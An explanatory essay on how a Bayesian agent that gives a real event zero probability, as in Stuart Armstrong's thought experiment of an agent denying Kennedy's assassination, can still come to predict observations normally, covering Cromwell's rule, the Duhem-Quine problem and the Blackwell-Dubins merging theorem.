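# Can a Bayesian agent that gives a real event zero probability still come to expect the right things?

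## What happens when a Bayesian agent gives a real event zero probability?

A Bayesian agent gives each proposition it considers a probability between 0 and 1, which represents how strongly it believes the proposition, and uses Bayes' rule to revise these probabilities as evidence comes in. If a probability starts at exactly zero, Bayes' rule will never raise it. An agent that begins certain that nobody would assassinate John F. Kennedy will therefore never believe that anybody did. In *JFK was not assassinated*, a LessWrong essay, Stuart Armstrong (2016) accepted this but argued that it may matter much less than it seems, because such an agent can end up expecting nearly everything that a well-informed person expects. The essay grew out of his work on the design of artificial agents, but the argument applies to anything that learns by Bayes' rule.

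### Bayes' rule

Suppose a drawer holds ten coins, nine ordinary and one with heads on both sides. Someone picks a coin at random, tosses it three times, and gets heads each time. How probable is it that the coin is two-headed?

Before the tosses the answer was 0.1. This is the *prior*, the probability an agent gives a hypothesis before it takes the evidence into account. The *likelihood* is the probability a hypothesis gives to the evidence observed: 1 for the two-headed coin, which cannot land any other way, and 1/8 for an ordinary one. Bayes' rule combines the two. With H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence,

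P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The left-hand side is the *posterior*, the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence. P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence. The agent finds it by multiplying each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood and adding the results. Here that comes to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/8 = 0.2125, so the posterior is 0.1 / 0.2125, or about 0.47.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the same operation in two steps. The agent assigns zero probability to every possibility that the evidence rules out, then multiplies the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they again sum to 1. The ratio between any two of these remaining probabilities stays the same.

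An agent's *predictive distribution* gives the probabilities of what it will see next. It averages the predictions of all the agent's hypotheses, weighting each prediction by the current probability of its hypothesis. Before the first toss, the agent gave heads a probability of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. After three heads, the new weights raise this to about 0.74.

### Why a zero never moves

Let P(H) = 0, and let E be any evidence with a positive probability. H and E together cannot be more probable than H alone, so

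P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E) ≤ P(H) / P(E) = 0

This is true however strong E is, and the same calculation applies to every later piece of evidence. An agent with a *zero prior* for the two-headed coin still gives it zero probability after a thousand heads in a row.

Evidence can overcome a very small prior, but not a prior of zero. Evidence carries one bit in favour of a hypothesis when it is twice as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, and each bit doubles the odds. Each head is one bit of evidence that the coin is two-headed rather than ordinary. If the prior for the two-headed coin is one in a million, twenty heads bring the odds to about even, since 2 to the power of 20 is slightly more than a million, and thirty bring them to about a thousand to one in favour. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* explains that a probability of 0 or 1 corresponds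 to infinite log odds (the logarithm of the odds), so an agent cannot reach either through any finite number of ordinary observations. By the same reasoning, an agent that starts at 0 or 1 cannot move away from it through such observations.

The count of twenty bits assumes that no other hypothesis explains the heads equally well. Suppose the agent also gives a prior of one in a thousand to the hypothesis that the person tossing has learnt to make any coin land heads. Any run of heads is equally likely under this hypothesis and the two-headed coin, so the tosses never change the ratio between their probabilities, and the probability of the two-headed coin levels off at about one in a thousand however long the run. A different kind of evidence, such as a look at the other side of the coin, can raise it further, but not if the agent gave the two-headed coin a prior of zero.

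The proof requires E to have had a positive probability, because one cannot divide by zero. Some theories of conditional probability define P(H | E) even when P(E) = 0. Rescorla (2024), in *Bayesian defeat of certainties*, uses one that originated with the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov to model agents who lose a certainty when they learn something they had given probability zero. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, points out that an agent can go from zero to high confidence in one proposition, provided the proposition it learns also started at zero.

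This exit is of little use to an agent that denies an assassination. Such an agent learns that newspapers carry certain reports, a film shows certain images and witnesses give certain accounts. People can fake films and witnesses can be wrong, so each piece of evidence had positive probability all along, and the one-line proof applies. Treating the evidence as uncertain does not help either, because Richard Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence takes a weighted average of conditional probabilities, and here every term in the average is zero.

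### The warning against zeros, and why they arise anyway

The standard warning against giving an event zero probability is Cromwell's rule, which the statistician Dennis Lindley named after Oliver Cromwell's 1650 plea to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken". Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law*, a page from a Cambridge programme on the public understanding of risk, states that only what logic can settle should have a probability of 0 or 1. Lindley's own example, quoted in Statistics How To's *Cromwell's Rule*, was the idea that the moon is made of green cheese. One should give the idea a little probability, because a person who gives it zero will never respond to any data.

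Philosophers debate a close relative of the rule called *regularity*, which says that a rational agent gives probability zero only to what it regards as impossible. David Lewis defended it by arguing that an agent who broke it would stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions whatever the evidence. Brian Skyrms added an argument from betting. An agent that gives an event probability zero should think zero is a fair price at which to sell a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens. But an agent who sells at that price cannot gain and, if the event is possible, might lose a dollar.

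Regularity runs into trouble when there are infinitely many possibilities. A dart that is equally likely to land anywhere on a square board could land with its exact centre on the vertical line through the middle. For every n, that line lies inside a strip 1/n as wide as the board, which has probability 1/n. The line's probability must therefore be smaller than every positive real number, and among the real numbers only zero is a probability that small. Lewis and Skyrms answered that the probability should be infinitesimal, greater than zero but smaller than any positive real number. Hájek, in *Staying Regular?*, replies that this starts an arms race which the defender of regularity loses, because for any fixed set of probability values, even one with infinitesimals, some space of possibilities is too large for regularity to hold. He credits this result to Alexander Pruss.

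These examples count against regularity as a universal norm, but they do little to excuse giving zero probability to an event like the one in Dallas. Easwaran answers the charge of stubbornness by arguing that if an agent can receive evidence that itself had probability zero, it can change its mind, and if it can't, its refusal to do so isn't stubborn. The second claim is plausible for the exact landing point of a dart, which no instrument could report, but not for a shooting in a public street, where there is plenty of evidence with positive probability and everybody else finds it convincing. One can reject regularity and still think Lindley was right about cases like this.

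Ordinary learning can still produce harmful zero probabilities. An agent that updates on E by Bayes' rule gives probability zero to E's being false. Rescorla's example is a scientist who accepts the result of an experiment and later hears that a laboratory assistant misreported it. If the scientist had updated strictly by the rule, they could not then use the correction to become less certain of the reported result.

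Leaving a hypothesis out has much the same effect as giving it zero probability. Greco (2025), in *Humility and Complexity*, argues that only an ideal reasoner could satisfy regularity, because the norm requires a probability for every coherent hypothesis, including that one is a brain in a vat. Exact Bayesian calculation becomes intractable as the number of hypotheses grows, so a limited agent has to build a small model of its situation first and do its probabilistic reasoning inside that model. Evidence cannot raise the probability of a hypothesis that the model does not contain. People can notice that a model has failed and build another. When a commenter asked whether Armstrong's agent might acquire new priors in a similar way, Armstrong answered that it might, but that this would be a different design. His agent changes its beliefs only by Bayesian updating, which leaves a zero probability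 at zero.

Finally, someone may set the probability to zero on purpose, the case that interested Armstrong. He had proposed, for example, a question-answering system that does not believe anyone will read its answers, and he wanted to know how believing something impossible would affect an agent's other beliefs.

### The agent in Dallas

Armstrong's thought experiment, published on 27 April 2016, describes an agent that gives a prior probability of zero to Kennedy ever being assassinated. The assassination is the *denied event*, a real event that the agent cannot believe in. A *normal agent* is identical except that it accepts the assassination on the usual evidence.

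The denier is dangerous before the shooting. If it were in charge of the president's security, it would send the Secret Service home because it gives the shooting zero probability.

Just after the shooting, the agent rejects everything it hears. It concludes that the films are fake or misread, the witnesses are deluded, and the body belongs to a twin or an actor, all as part of a vast conspiracy to hide that Kennedy is alive. It even takes the familiar conspiracy theories about the case for decoys, because in all of them somebody killed the president, though they differ over who.

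The agent then investigates, and every attempt to expose the fakers fails. It gradually stops expecting a confession or a discovery that overturns the official account. It comes to expect that the next document or witness will indicate that the assassination happened, because conspirators who have faked things this well so far will presumably go on doing so. Its predictions about what it will find in the archives start to become accurate, even though it still wrongly believes the assassination was faked.

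If it carries on to the point of exhausting every line of inquiry, it may give up the conspiracy as well. A perfect and undetectable conspiracy is itself extremely improbable, and at some point a miracle becomes the better bet. Armstrong's version is that Lee Harvey Oswald fired and missed, and that at the same moment the president's head exploded from unrelated natural causes. An agent that admits one miracle has to take others seriously, so it looks for them, finds none, and settles on a single unrepeatable miracle that left no physical trace. (How improbable each of these explanations is to begin with, and why the agent turns to them in this order, are matters for later sections.)

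The agent's denial narrows as evidence accumulates. At first it insists that Kennedy did not die. By the end it accepts that he died in Dallas, in that car, at that moment, and denies only that a gunman killed him. It never gave his death zero probability, so enough evidence could make it drop its more extravagant claim that he survived.

Armstrong concludes that the agent's probabilities for future events are now "almost indistinguishable" from a normal agent's, and that the zero prior "has been negated, not in theory but in practice". He gives a verbal argument for this but no calculation. Because he says "almost", readers could still disagree about how large the remaining difference is and whether it ever matters.

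### Belief about the event and expectation of evidence

Armstrong's conclusion is consistent with the proof that a probability of zero never changes, because the proof concerns the agent's posterior for the denied event, while his conclusion concerns its predictive distribution. Armstrong compared the agent to a believer in psychic powers who has an excuse ready for every failed experiment. Such a person still believes in the powers but has come to expect the experiments to fail.

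A Bayesian agent can give a real event zero probability and still expect the right observations. To predict its next observation, the agent multiplies the probability each hypothesis gives that observation by the hypothesis's current probability, then adds the results. A hypothesis with a zero prior adds nothing to the sum. Whether leaving it out changes the total depends on what the remaining hypotheses predict and how probable they are.

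The drawer of coins is a small example of this. Suppose a denier gives probability zero to the two-headed coin, 0.001 to a trained thrower who can make any coin land heads, and the rest to an ordinary coin tossed fairly. After twenty heads in a row, it is about 99.9 per cent sure of the trained thrower and gives another head a probability of about 99.95 per cent. A normal agent that began with 0.1 for the two-headed coin gives another head a probability above 99.999 per cent. The two agents would be hard to tell apart by their bets on the next toss.

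The thrower now offers to turn the coin over. The normal agent expects a second head, with a probability of about 0.99, while the denier expects a tail. If a head appears, the denier needs another explanation, such as a switched coin or a trick of the eye, to which it had already given some probability. Otherwise, it had also given zero probability to seeing a second head, and it cannot use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs.

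## How does the agent explain evidence for an event it holds impossible?

A Bayesian agent that gives zero probability to the true explanation of its evidence divides all its probability among the explanations it considers possible. Bayes' rule determines how much each one receives, so the agent needs no special programming to explain the evidence in other ways.

Write H0 for the hypothesis that the denied event happened, and H1, H2 and so on for the hypotheses on which it did not. A normal agent gives each hypothesis a posterior proportional to its prior times its likelihood. The denier does the same sum with H0 left out:

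P(H1 | E) = P(H1) × P(E | H1) / [P(H1) × P(E | H1) + P(H2) × P(E | H2) + …]

An agent that holds an event impossible keeps the same ratios between the remaining hypotheses as a normal agent. Suppose a normal agent is 99.9 per cent sure of an assassination, and gives 0.09 per cent to a forgery and 0.01 per cent to a freak accident. On the same evidence, an agent that holds the assassination impossible gives 90 per cent to the forgery and 10 per cent to the accident.

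The denier therefore believes exactly what the normal agent would believe on the supposition that the event did not happen. A historian who is sure that the president was killed in Dallas, when asked how the films and the autopsy could have come about if nobody had killed him, will probably answer that someone must have faked them. The denier actually believes this hypothetical answer.

The agent favours whichever remaining hypothesis has the largest product of prior and likelihood, and that hypothesis can still be a very bad explanation. The physicist E. T. Jaynes gave an example in *Multiple hypothesis testing*, a section of his textbook *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*. A robot has a box of machine parts and knows of only two possibilities, that one third of the parts are defective or that one sixth are. It starts with odds of ten to one in favour of one sixth, then tests fifty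 parts and finds them all defective. Its odds are now 10^14 to one in favour of one third, although the probability of fifty defective parts in a row under that hypothesis was only about 10^-24. The robot still gives the next part a two-thirds probability of being sound.

Jaynes then added another hypothesis, that the machine has broken down and 99 per cent of its output is defective, with a prior of one in a million. Ten defective parts in a row make this hypothesis almost as probable as the other two combined, and the eleventh makes it more probable than not. The robot's confidence that one third of the parts are defective peaks after seven parts and then collapses. A robot that gave the breakdown a zero prior would go on expecting two sound parts in every three. An agent that gives a real event zero probability avoids this error only if one of the hypotheses it does allow fits the evidence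 about as well as the truth does.

### Telepathy and deception

People who doubt reports of telepathy reason much like the denier, but they don't give anything a probability of zero. In *Queer uses for probability theory* (2003), a later chapter of the same book, Jaynes asked what probability one should give to extrasensory perception. He rejected zero as "too dogmatic" and settled on about one in ten billion.

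The test case in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers* is an experiment that Soal and Bateman reported in 1954. Gloria Stewart tried to guess cards 37,100 times, with a one in five chance of being right each time. Chance alone would give an average of 7,420 correct guesses, with a standard deviation of 77. She reportedly made 9,410, which is 25.8 standard deviations higher. This result would be about 10^136 times more probable if telepathy had raised her success rate to the reported 25.36 per cent than if she had guessed by chance. An agent that considered only chance and telepathy would become practically certain of telepathy, even from a prior of one in ten billion.

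Jaynes was unconvinced because there are other ways to arrive at such a report. Someone might have made mistakes in the records, Mrs Stewart might have used a small mirror, or the experimenters might have left out her bad days or invented the data. He grouped all of these under "deception", whether deliberate or not. Deception can produce the reported score about as easily as telepathy can, so the score cannot separate them, any more than a run of heads could separate the trained thrower from the two-headed coin. Once the data have made chance negligible,

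P(telepathy | report) ≈ P(telepathy) / [P(telepathy) + P(deception)]

The number of correct guesses does not appear in this formula. Suppose deception has a prior of one in a thousand (an assumed figure) and telepathy has Jaynes's prior of one in ten billion. A modest result that is a thousand times more probable under either hypothesis than under chance raises deception to about one half and telepathy to about one in twenty million. Mrs Stewart's result raises each to about a thousand times its prior, which makes deception almost certain but leaves telepathy at about one in ten million.

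A result can even count against telepathy if it is too good. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, imagined a subject who names a thousand cards without an error. Defenders of telepathy say it is a delicate ability that depends on the right psychological conditions, so even they should not expect a perfect score, whereas a cheat could easily produce one. Dorling concluded that such a result would discredit the defenders' claims, and he doubted that experimenters who obtained it would dare to publish.

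Jaynes insisted that his disbelief was not dogmatic. The same data would convince him if experimenters could make deception less probable than telepathy. He had faced such disbelief himself. When he and a colleague, G. L. Bretthorst, announced a method for estimating frequencies that was orders of magnitude better than the existing ones, other researchers at first found it easier to believe that the two were charlatans. They won people over by giving away the program so that doubters could run it on their own data. Jaynes also recalled that when the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace was young, educated people dismissed stones falling from the sky as folklore. Laplace and others changed their minds after scientists studied the fragments of a fall at L'Aigle in 1803.

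In each of these cases, ruling out deception makes the surprising truth more probable, but this doesn't happen for the denier. If an investigation showed that nobody could have faked the films from Dallas, a sceptic with a very low prior for the assassination would start to believe in it. The denier would instead turn to the next most probable explanation of the films that doesn't involve an assassination.

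### Which assumption takes the blame?

Philosophers of science call a general form of this problem the Duhem–Quine problem. A theory rarely predicts anything by itself. Predicting what an astronomer will see, for example, requires a theory of gravity and assumptions about which bodies are present and how telescopes work. If the prediction fails, the theory or at least one assumption must be wrong, but logic alone cannot determine which. Pierre Duhem made this point about physics, and W. V. Quine extended it to all beliefs about the world.

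*How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) uses the discovery of Neptune to illustrate how people can keep a theory despite evidence that seems to contradict it. Uranus did not move as Newton's theory of gravity seemed to require. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept the theory, dropped the assumption that astronomers had found all the planets, and calculated where an unseen one would have to be. *The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016) quotes the letter of 25 September 1846 in which Johann Galle of the Berlin Observatory told Le Verrier that the planet "really exists". Le Verrier later explained deviations in Mercury's orbit the same way, by inferring another planet, Vulcan. He died convinced that Vulcan existed, but it did not, and Einstein's general relativity eventually accounted for Mercury's orbit without it.

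People often call a rescue of this kind *ad hoc*. In Gershman's account, the term just means a hypothesis with a low prior and a high likelihood, whose quality depends only on those two numbers. A conspiracy to fake a president's death and an unseen planet fit this description equally well.

Bayes' rule determines how much a failed prediction should lower the probability of each assumption behind it. Dorling's example comes from the nineteenth century, when Adams corrected an error by Laplace and showed that Newton's theory did not, after all, explain why the moon was slowly speeding up. Dorling supposed that an astronomer of the time would have given a probability of 0.9 to the theory and 0.6 to a side assumption, that tidal friction and similar effects on the Earth's rotation were too small to matter. The failed prediction lowers the probability of the theory only to 0.897, but lowers that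 of the side assumption to about 0.003.

The theory can keep most of its probability even if it starts out less probable than the side assumption. Dorling showed this by roughly swapping the starting numbers. With the theory at 0.6 and the side assumption at 0.9, the theory falls only to 0.56, while the side assumption falls to 0.067. Newton's theory did well because its rivals mostly could not explain the moon's motion either. Dorling estimated that only about 2 per cent of the probability an astronomer gave to those rivals belonged to theories that could. Where a rival theory easily predicts the awkward result, as he thought was usual in the social sciences, the original theory should lose more probability.

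The denier's theory has such a rival, since an assassination would produce evidence of an assassination. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure that nobody will shoot Kennedy, and thinks there is one chance in a million that people would fake evidence on the scale needed. Dorling's formula for a case with a successful rival multiplies the odds on the theory by the probability that the side assumption is false, which here is one in a million. The odds on "nobody shot him" drop from nine to one in favour to about nine in a million, so this person gives up the theory.

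Strevens (2001), in *The Bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses*, argued that the standard Bayesian solution begged the question against those who say that the problem has no solution, and offered an alternative. His formula, as Gershman gives it, applies when the evidence bears on a theory h only by refuting the combination of h with a side assumption a:

P(h | evidence) = P(h) × [1 − P(a | h)] / [1 − P(a | h) × P(h)]

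Let h be "nobody assassinated Kennedy" and a be "the films, witnesses and records are honest". The table applies the formula assuming that the probability of a is 0.9, whether or not h is true. The numbers are assumed, and the probability of faked evidence is set far higher than it was in Dallas so that the shift is easy to see.

| Prior of h | Posterior of h | Posterior of a |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
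| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The more confident the agent is that nobody assassinated Kennedy, the more it blames the records. The last row describes the denier, who gives the assassination a probability of zero and therefore its negation a probability of one. The denier must put all the blame on the side assumption, even if it had considered that assumption very probable. It follows the same formula as everyone else, and differs from a very confident person only in that no amount of honest-looking evidence can change how it divides the blame.

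Critics deny that this kind of calculation solves Duhem's problem. Mayo argues in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics* that reconstructing a case in Bayesian terms does not help to settle which hypothesis scientists *ought* to blame. The denier supports her complaint, since it calculates correctly and still blames the wrong hypothesis. But to predict what such an agent will believe, we only need to know which hypothesis the rule will lead it to blame.

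### The explanations left to the denier

"The records are not honest" could mean many things, and different versions lead the agent to expect different evidence. The table below lists five explanations the denier could turn to. The priors are assumed numbers chosen to make the reasoning easy to follow, not estimates from data.

| Hypothesis | Assumed prior | Prediction for the next piece of evidence |
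|---|---|---|
| Sloppy conspiracy | 10^-6 | It probably points to an assassination, but it may expose the fakers |
| Flawless conspiracy | 0 or 10^-9, depending on the case | It points to an assassination, without exception |
| One-off miracle | 10^-30 | It points to an assassination, and nature behaves normally everywhere else |
| Frequent miracles | No fixed value | It points to an assassination, but other observations will break the laws of nature |
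| The agent's own senses or mind at fault | No fixed value | It may be noise or more of the same false story, depending on the fault |

Before the shooting, the agent gives nearly all its probability to an uneventful visit to Dallas. That hypothesis predicts no films of a shooting and no funeral, so the agent soon abandons it. A simple mistake, such as a false first report, might explain the news for an hour or two. After that, the agent has only hypotheses that it used to consider absurd.

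A *conspiracy hypothesis* says that people faked the evidence. Its *slip rate* is the chance that one check of the evidence exposes the conspiracy, if there is one. The sloppy version has the highest prior because people do sometimes forge documents and lie together, and they usually make mistakes. The flawless version has a slip rate of zero. In one case, the agent gives it a prior a thousand times lower than the sloppy version's, because thousands of people would have to keep a secret without a single error. In the other case, the agent gives it a prior of zero, because the agent considers such a performance impossible or has never thought of it.

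Under the *one-off miracle* hypothesis, a single, physically undetectable exception to the usual course of nature produced the evidence. Its prior of 10^-30 represents an agent that trusts the laws of nature very strongly but not absolutely. Each prior covers its whole hypothesis, so the prior for a conspiracy already accounts for the chance that the conspirators would choose to stage this particular shooting.

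On the first evening, the conspiracies and the one-off miracle all explain the news about equally well, so their likelihoods cancel and the agent divides its belief in proportion to the priors. If the flawless conspiracy has a prior of 10^-9, the agent gives the sloppy conspiracy a probability of about 99.9 per cent. If the flawless conspiracy has a prior of zero, the agent gives the sloppy one everything except about one part in 10^24, which goes to the miracle. The agent is now nearly certain of something it had thought a million to one against that morning. A normal agent with a prior of one in a thousand for an assassination would give the sloppy conspiracy a probability of about one in a thousand that evening.

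From then on, the hypotheses differ in what they predict. Every clean check counts against the sloppy conspiracy, and the slip rate determines how quickly the agent abandons it. No check can count against the flawless conspiracy or the one-off miracle, because both are *equivalent hypotheses*. Under each of them, the denied event did not happen, but the agent should expect the same observations as if it had.

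Frequent miracles are easier to test for, because they should also occur outside Dallas. Suppose one observation in a thousand visibly broke a law of nature. The chance of making ten thousand observations without seeing a violation would be about 1 in 22,000. An agent that has watched the world for years has made far more observations than that without seeing one, which nearly rules out the hypothesis that miracles are frequent.

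### Could the agent doubt its own mind?

A person who had to choose between a perfect conspiracy and a miracle might question their own sanity. MrMind, a commenter on the forum where Armstrong published his essay, asked whether the agent ever would. Armstrong replied that technically it would not, because an expected utility maximiser does not have a model of itself, though in practice it might behave in ways that looked like self-doubt. Another commenter, Lumifer, asked what would stop such an agent from having one. Armstrong conceded that it could, but said that the real obstacle was the zero prior.

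If the agent can model itself, it can treat "my senses or my mind are at fault" as another hypothesis, with a prior and a likelihood. The prior should be far higher than 10^-30, since cameras break, memories become corrupted and people hallucinate. How well the hypothesis explains the evidence depends on the kind of fault.

A random fault explains the evidence poorly because noise would not make the records from Dallas agree with one another. If a random fault had a one in two chance of producing each consistent item, a hundred independent items would favor a hypothesis that predicted them all over the random fault by a factor of about 10^30.

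A narrow and stable delusion explains the evidence much better. Suppose the agent's mind works perfectly, except that it turns every record about Kennedy into a record of an assassination. This is another equivalent hypothesis, a flawless forgery inside the agent's mind, so more evidence from Dallas will never count against it. The agent will settle on Armstrong's single miracle only if it gives this delusion an even lower prior, and it is hard to see why it should. Believing it has this delusion would do little damage to the agent's other beliefs, because it could still trust its senses about everything except Kennedy.

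Believing in a general fault would do much more damage. Take a sensor that reports rain with probability 0.99 when it is raining and 0.01 when it is not. If the agent trusts the sensor, a report of rain multiplies the odds of rain by 99. If the agent gives a probability of one half to its inputs being faulty, and a faulty input reports rain half the time whatever the weather, the same report multiplies the odds by only about 3. If it gives the fault a probability of 0.9, the report multiplies them by about 1.2. The agent would then learn almost nothing from what it saw, whether about the weather or the president. Gershman describes a similar effect in public life, where people who want to dismiss unwelcome reports attack the news media as a whole instead of disputing each report, much as Galileo's critics questioned his telescope when he reported mountains on the moon.

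Scientists can often test an observer whose reports they doubt. In the 1920s, Hans Pettersson's assistants reported flashes on a screen that Ernest Rutherford's assistants did not see in similar experiments. James Chadwick showed that Pettersson's assistants reported flashes at the same rate even when no particles could have caused them. An agent that suspects its whole mind cannot test itself as cleanly, because it would have to use that same mind to interpret the result. It can still notice that its predictions about the weather keep coming true, which would be surprising if its senses were producing noise.

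A person could escape the false belief through self-doubt, because someone who suspects their own mind can also suspect their certainty that nobody assassinated Kennedy. Jaynes suggested something similar for his robot. Ideally, its memory would record that some unreliable human had said a box was either one-third or one-sixth defective, rather than the bare claim, so that the robot could question the source. The denier's zero prior does not come from a source it can question. V_V, one of Armstrong's commenters, pointed out that a sufficiently well-informed agent might infer that its builders had planted false beliefs in it. The denier could indeed become almost sure that its designers had made it reject the assassination whether or not it happened. But "there was an assassination and my mind is at fault" cannot be more probable than "there was an assassination", so its probability is zero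 too.

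## When do the agent's predictions become normal again?

An agent that denies the assassination can predict the next piece of evidence almost as well as a normal agent while it is still sure of a conspiracy, because it can learn how careful the conspirators are. To agree with the normal agent about the whole future, it must also have given some equivalent hypothesis a positive prior. The size of that prior limits the total of its remaining mistakes.

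### Learning how careful the conspirators are

Suppose the denier is convinced that people faked the evidence from Dallas but has no idea how good they are at it. It starts with a uniform prior on the slip rate s, which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. One check comes out clean with probability 1 − s, and n checks in a row with probability (1 − s)^n. After n clean checks, Bayes' rule turns the flat prior into the density (n + 1)(1 − s)^n, which is concentrated near zero when n is large. The chance that the next check exposes the conspiracy is the average of s under this density, with the integral running from 0 to 1:

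∫ s (n + 1)(1 − s)^n ds = 1 / (n + 2)

This is a case of Laplace's rule of succession. Before the first check, the denier gives exposure an even chance. After ten clean checks it gives a chance of one in 12, and after 1,000 it gives one in 1,002, or about 0.1 per cent.

At that point the denier still believes in the conspiracy but thinks the conspirators rarely slip. Averaged over all slip rates, the probability of n clean checks is 1/(n + 1). A thousand such checks therefore make the conspiracy only about a thousand times less probable relative to a hypothesis that predicted them all. If the conspiracy has a prior of 10^-6 and its only rival is a one-off miracle with a prior of 10^-30, the odds after those checks are still about 10^21 to one in favour of the conspiracy.

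The statistician Harold Jeffreys described this kind of learning in 1938, when he wrote that once a law has fitted a large body of data, the probability of a further inference from it "approaches certainty whether the law is true or not". The denier's law is that the conspirators leave no traces, and its inferences from this law keep coming true although there are no conspirators. Vovk (2024), in *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*, takes Jeffreys's remark from Philip Dawid, who named a forecasting result after it and admitted that his reading distorted the original.

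After 1,000 clean checks, the denier still gives exposure at the next check a probability of 0.1 per cent. A normal agent that gave the conspiracy one chance in a thousand on the first evening would by then give exposure about one chance in a billion. This difference of about a tenth of a percentage point would rarely affect a decision about a single check. But the denier thinks exposure is about a million times more likely, so it would accept some bets at very long odds that the normal agent would refuse.

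The result also depends on two assumptions. The first is that every check is equally hard for the conspirators to pass. The denier may learn a lot about the next newspaper report from a thousand earlier ones but very little about an exhumation, for which it would have to learn a separate slip rate. The second is that the prior gives some probability to slip rates arbitrarily close to zero. A denier that gave no probability to slip rates below one in a hundred would keep expecting exposure at least that often for as long as it believed in the conspiracy.

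### When two agents come to agree

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result in 1962. It concerns *merging*, the convergence of two agents' predictive distributions as they see the same evidence. Write N for the normal agent's predictive distribution and D for the denier's, each covering infinite sequences of observations x1, x2, and so on. The theorem requires *absolute continuity*, which here means that the normal agent gives zero probability to everything the denier does:

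if D(A) = 0, then N(A) = 0, for every event A

Given this condition, Blackwell and Dubins proved that

sup_A | N(A | x1, …, xn) − D(A | x1, …, xn) | → 0 as n → ∞, with N-probability 1

The expression sup_A picks out the event on which the two agents differ most, so convergence there means convergence on every event at once. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) gives the example of two people who start with different opinions about a coin's bias and watch the same tosses. They eventually agree closely about the next toss, about whether more than half of the remaining tosses will be heads, and about whether the long-run proportion of heads will be exactly one half. "With N-probability 1" means that the normal agent assigns a total probability of zero to the sequences on which the two agents fail to converge.

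Now let the events include what happened in Dallas as well as what the agents observe, and let A be "somebody assassinated Kennedy". Then D(A) = 0 while N(A) is positive, so absolute continuity fails. The theorem's conclusion fails too, because the normal agent's probability for A rises towards 1 while the denier's stays at 0.

The condition can still hold if we restrict the events to observations. Let P0 be the distribution of observations that an assassination would produce. An equivalent hypothesis, by definition, produces the same distribution. If the denier gives such a hypothesis a prior of w, then the denier's probability D(x) for any sequence of observations x is at least w × P0(x), because the denier's other hypotheses can only add to the total.

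The normal agent gives the assassination some prior q and otherwise agrees with the denier, so

N(x) = q × P0(x) + (1 − q) × D(x)

Since P0(x) is at most D(x)/w, N(x) is at most D(x) × (q/w + 1 − q), which in turn is at most D(x)/w. Rearranging gives

D(x) ≥ w × N(x)

The same inequality holds for every event about the observations, so if the denier gives such an event zero probability, the normal agent must too. This property, absolute continuity, holds for any positive w, whether 10^-9 or 10^-30. (A later section deals with deniers that have no equivalent hypothesis.) In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) calls an inequality of this form *dominance* and notes that game theorists call it having a "grain of truth". The denier has a grain of truth about what it will observe, even though it gives the real event zero probability.

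The theorem also assumes countable additivity, which means that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. In *Merging and Testing Opinions*, Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014) showed that without this assumption two agents can have compatible opinions, satisfy a standard set of axioms for rational choice and still disagree for ever. They explain that two distributions can agree about every finite stretch of observations but differ about the infinite sequence, so no data favour one over the other. The denier and the normal agent are in a similar position over the assassination itself, even though both respect countable additivity.

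### The next check and the rest of time

The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved a converse to Blackwell and Dubins's theorem in 1994. In Pomatto and colleagues' version, absolute continuity must hold if the denier assigns positive probability to every finite sequence of observations and merges with the normal agent. So a denier that fails absolute continuity can't come to agree with the normal agent about everything it might observe, however much evidence they share.

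A denier whose only explanation is a conspiracy, and who puts a uniform prior on its slip rate, fails it. After n clean checks, this denier gives m further clean checks a probability of (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which falls to zero as m grows. The denier is therefore certain that some check will eventually expose the fakers, however many clean checks it has seen. The table shows this denier's predictions.

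| Clean checks so far | Exposure at the next check | Exposure within the next 1,000 checks | Exposure at some time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 98.9% | 100% |
| 100 | 0.98% | 90.8% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 50.0% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 9.1% | 100% |

After 1,000 clean checks, the denier's forecast for the next check is almost normal, but the agent still sees an even chance that the next 1,000 will reveal what it believes is the truth. It could therefore reasonably keep paying for investigations.

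Mathematicians distinguish two kinds of merging. Under *strong merging*, the kind in Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, the agents come to agree about every event, including those that no finite number of observations could settle. Under *weak merging*, they only have to come to agree about the next observation and any fixed number of observations after it. Leike notes that Laplace's rule merges weakly with any process that produces slips independently at a constant rate, but that no single agent can merge strongly with all such processes.

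The kind of merging to expect depends on the ratio of the probabilities that the two agents gave to the evidence so far, D(x1, …, xn)/N(x1, …, xn). The normal agent is almost certain that every check will come out clean, so after n clean checks the ratio is roughly 1/(n + 1). This ratio falls to zero, so absolute continuity fails. Kalai and Lehrer showed that weak merging still follows if the quotient of each ratio and the one before it approaches 1. Here that quotient is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which approaches 1, so the predictions merge weakly.

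An equivalent hypothesis turns weak merging into strong merging. Suppose the denier also gives the flawless conspiracy a prior of 10^-9, against 10^-6 for the conspiracy with an unknown slip rate. After 999 clean checks, the two are equally probable. After a million, the denier is about 99.9 per cent confident that the conspiracy is flawless and that nothing will ever expose the fakers. Leike uses the same mathematics to show how an agent can become confident that all ravens are black after seeing only some of them. In both cases, the agent must start with a positive probability that there are no exceptions.

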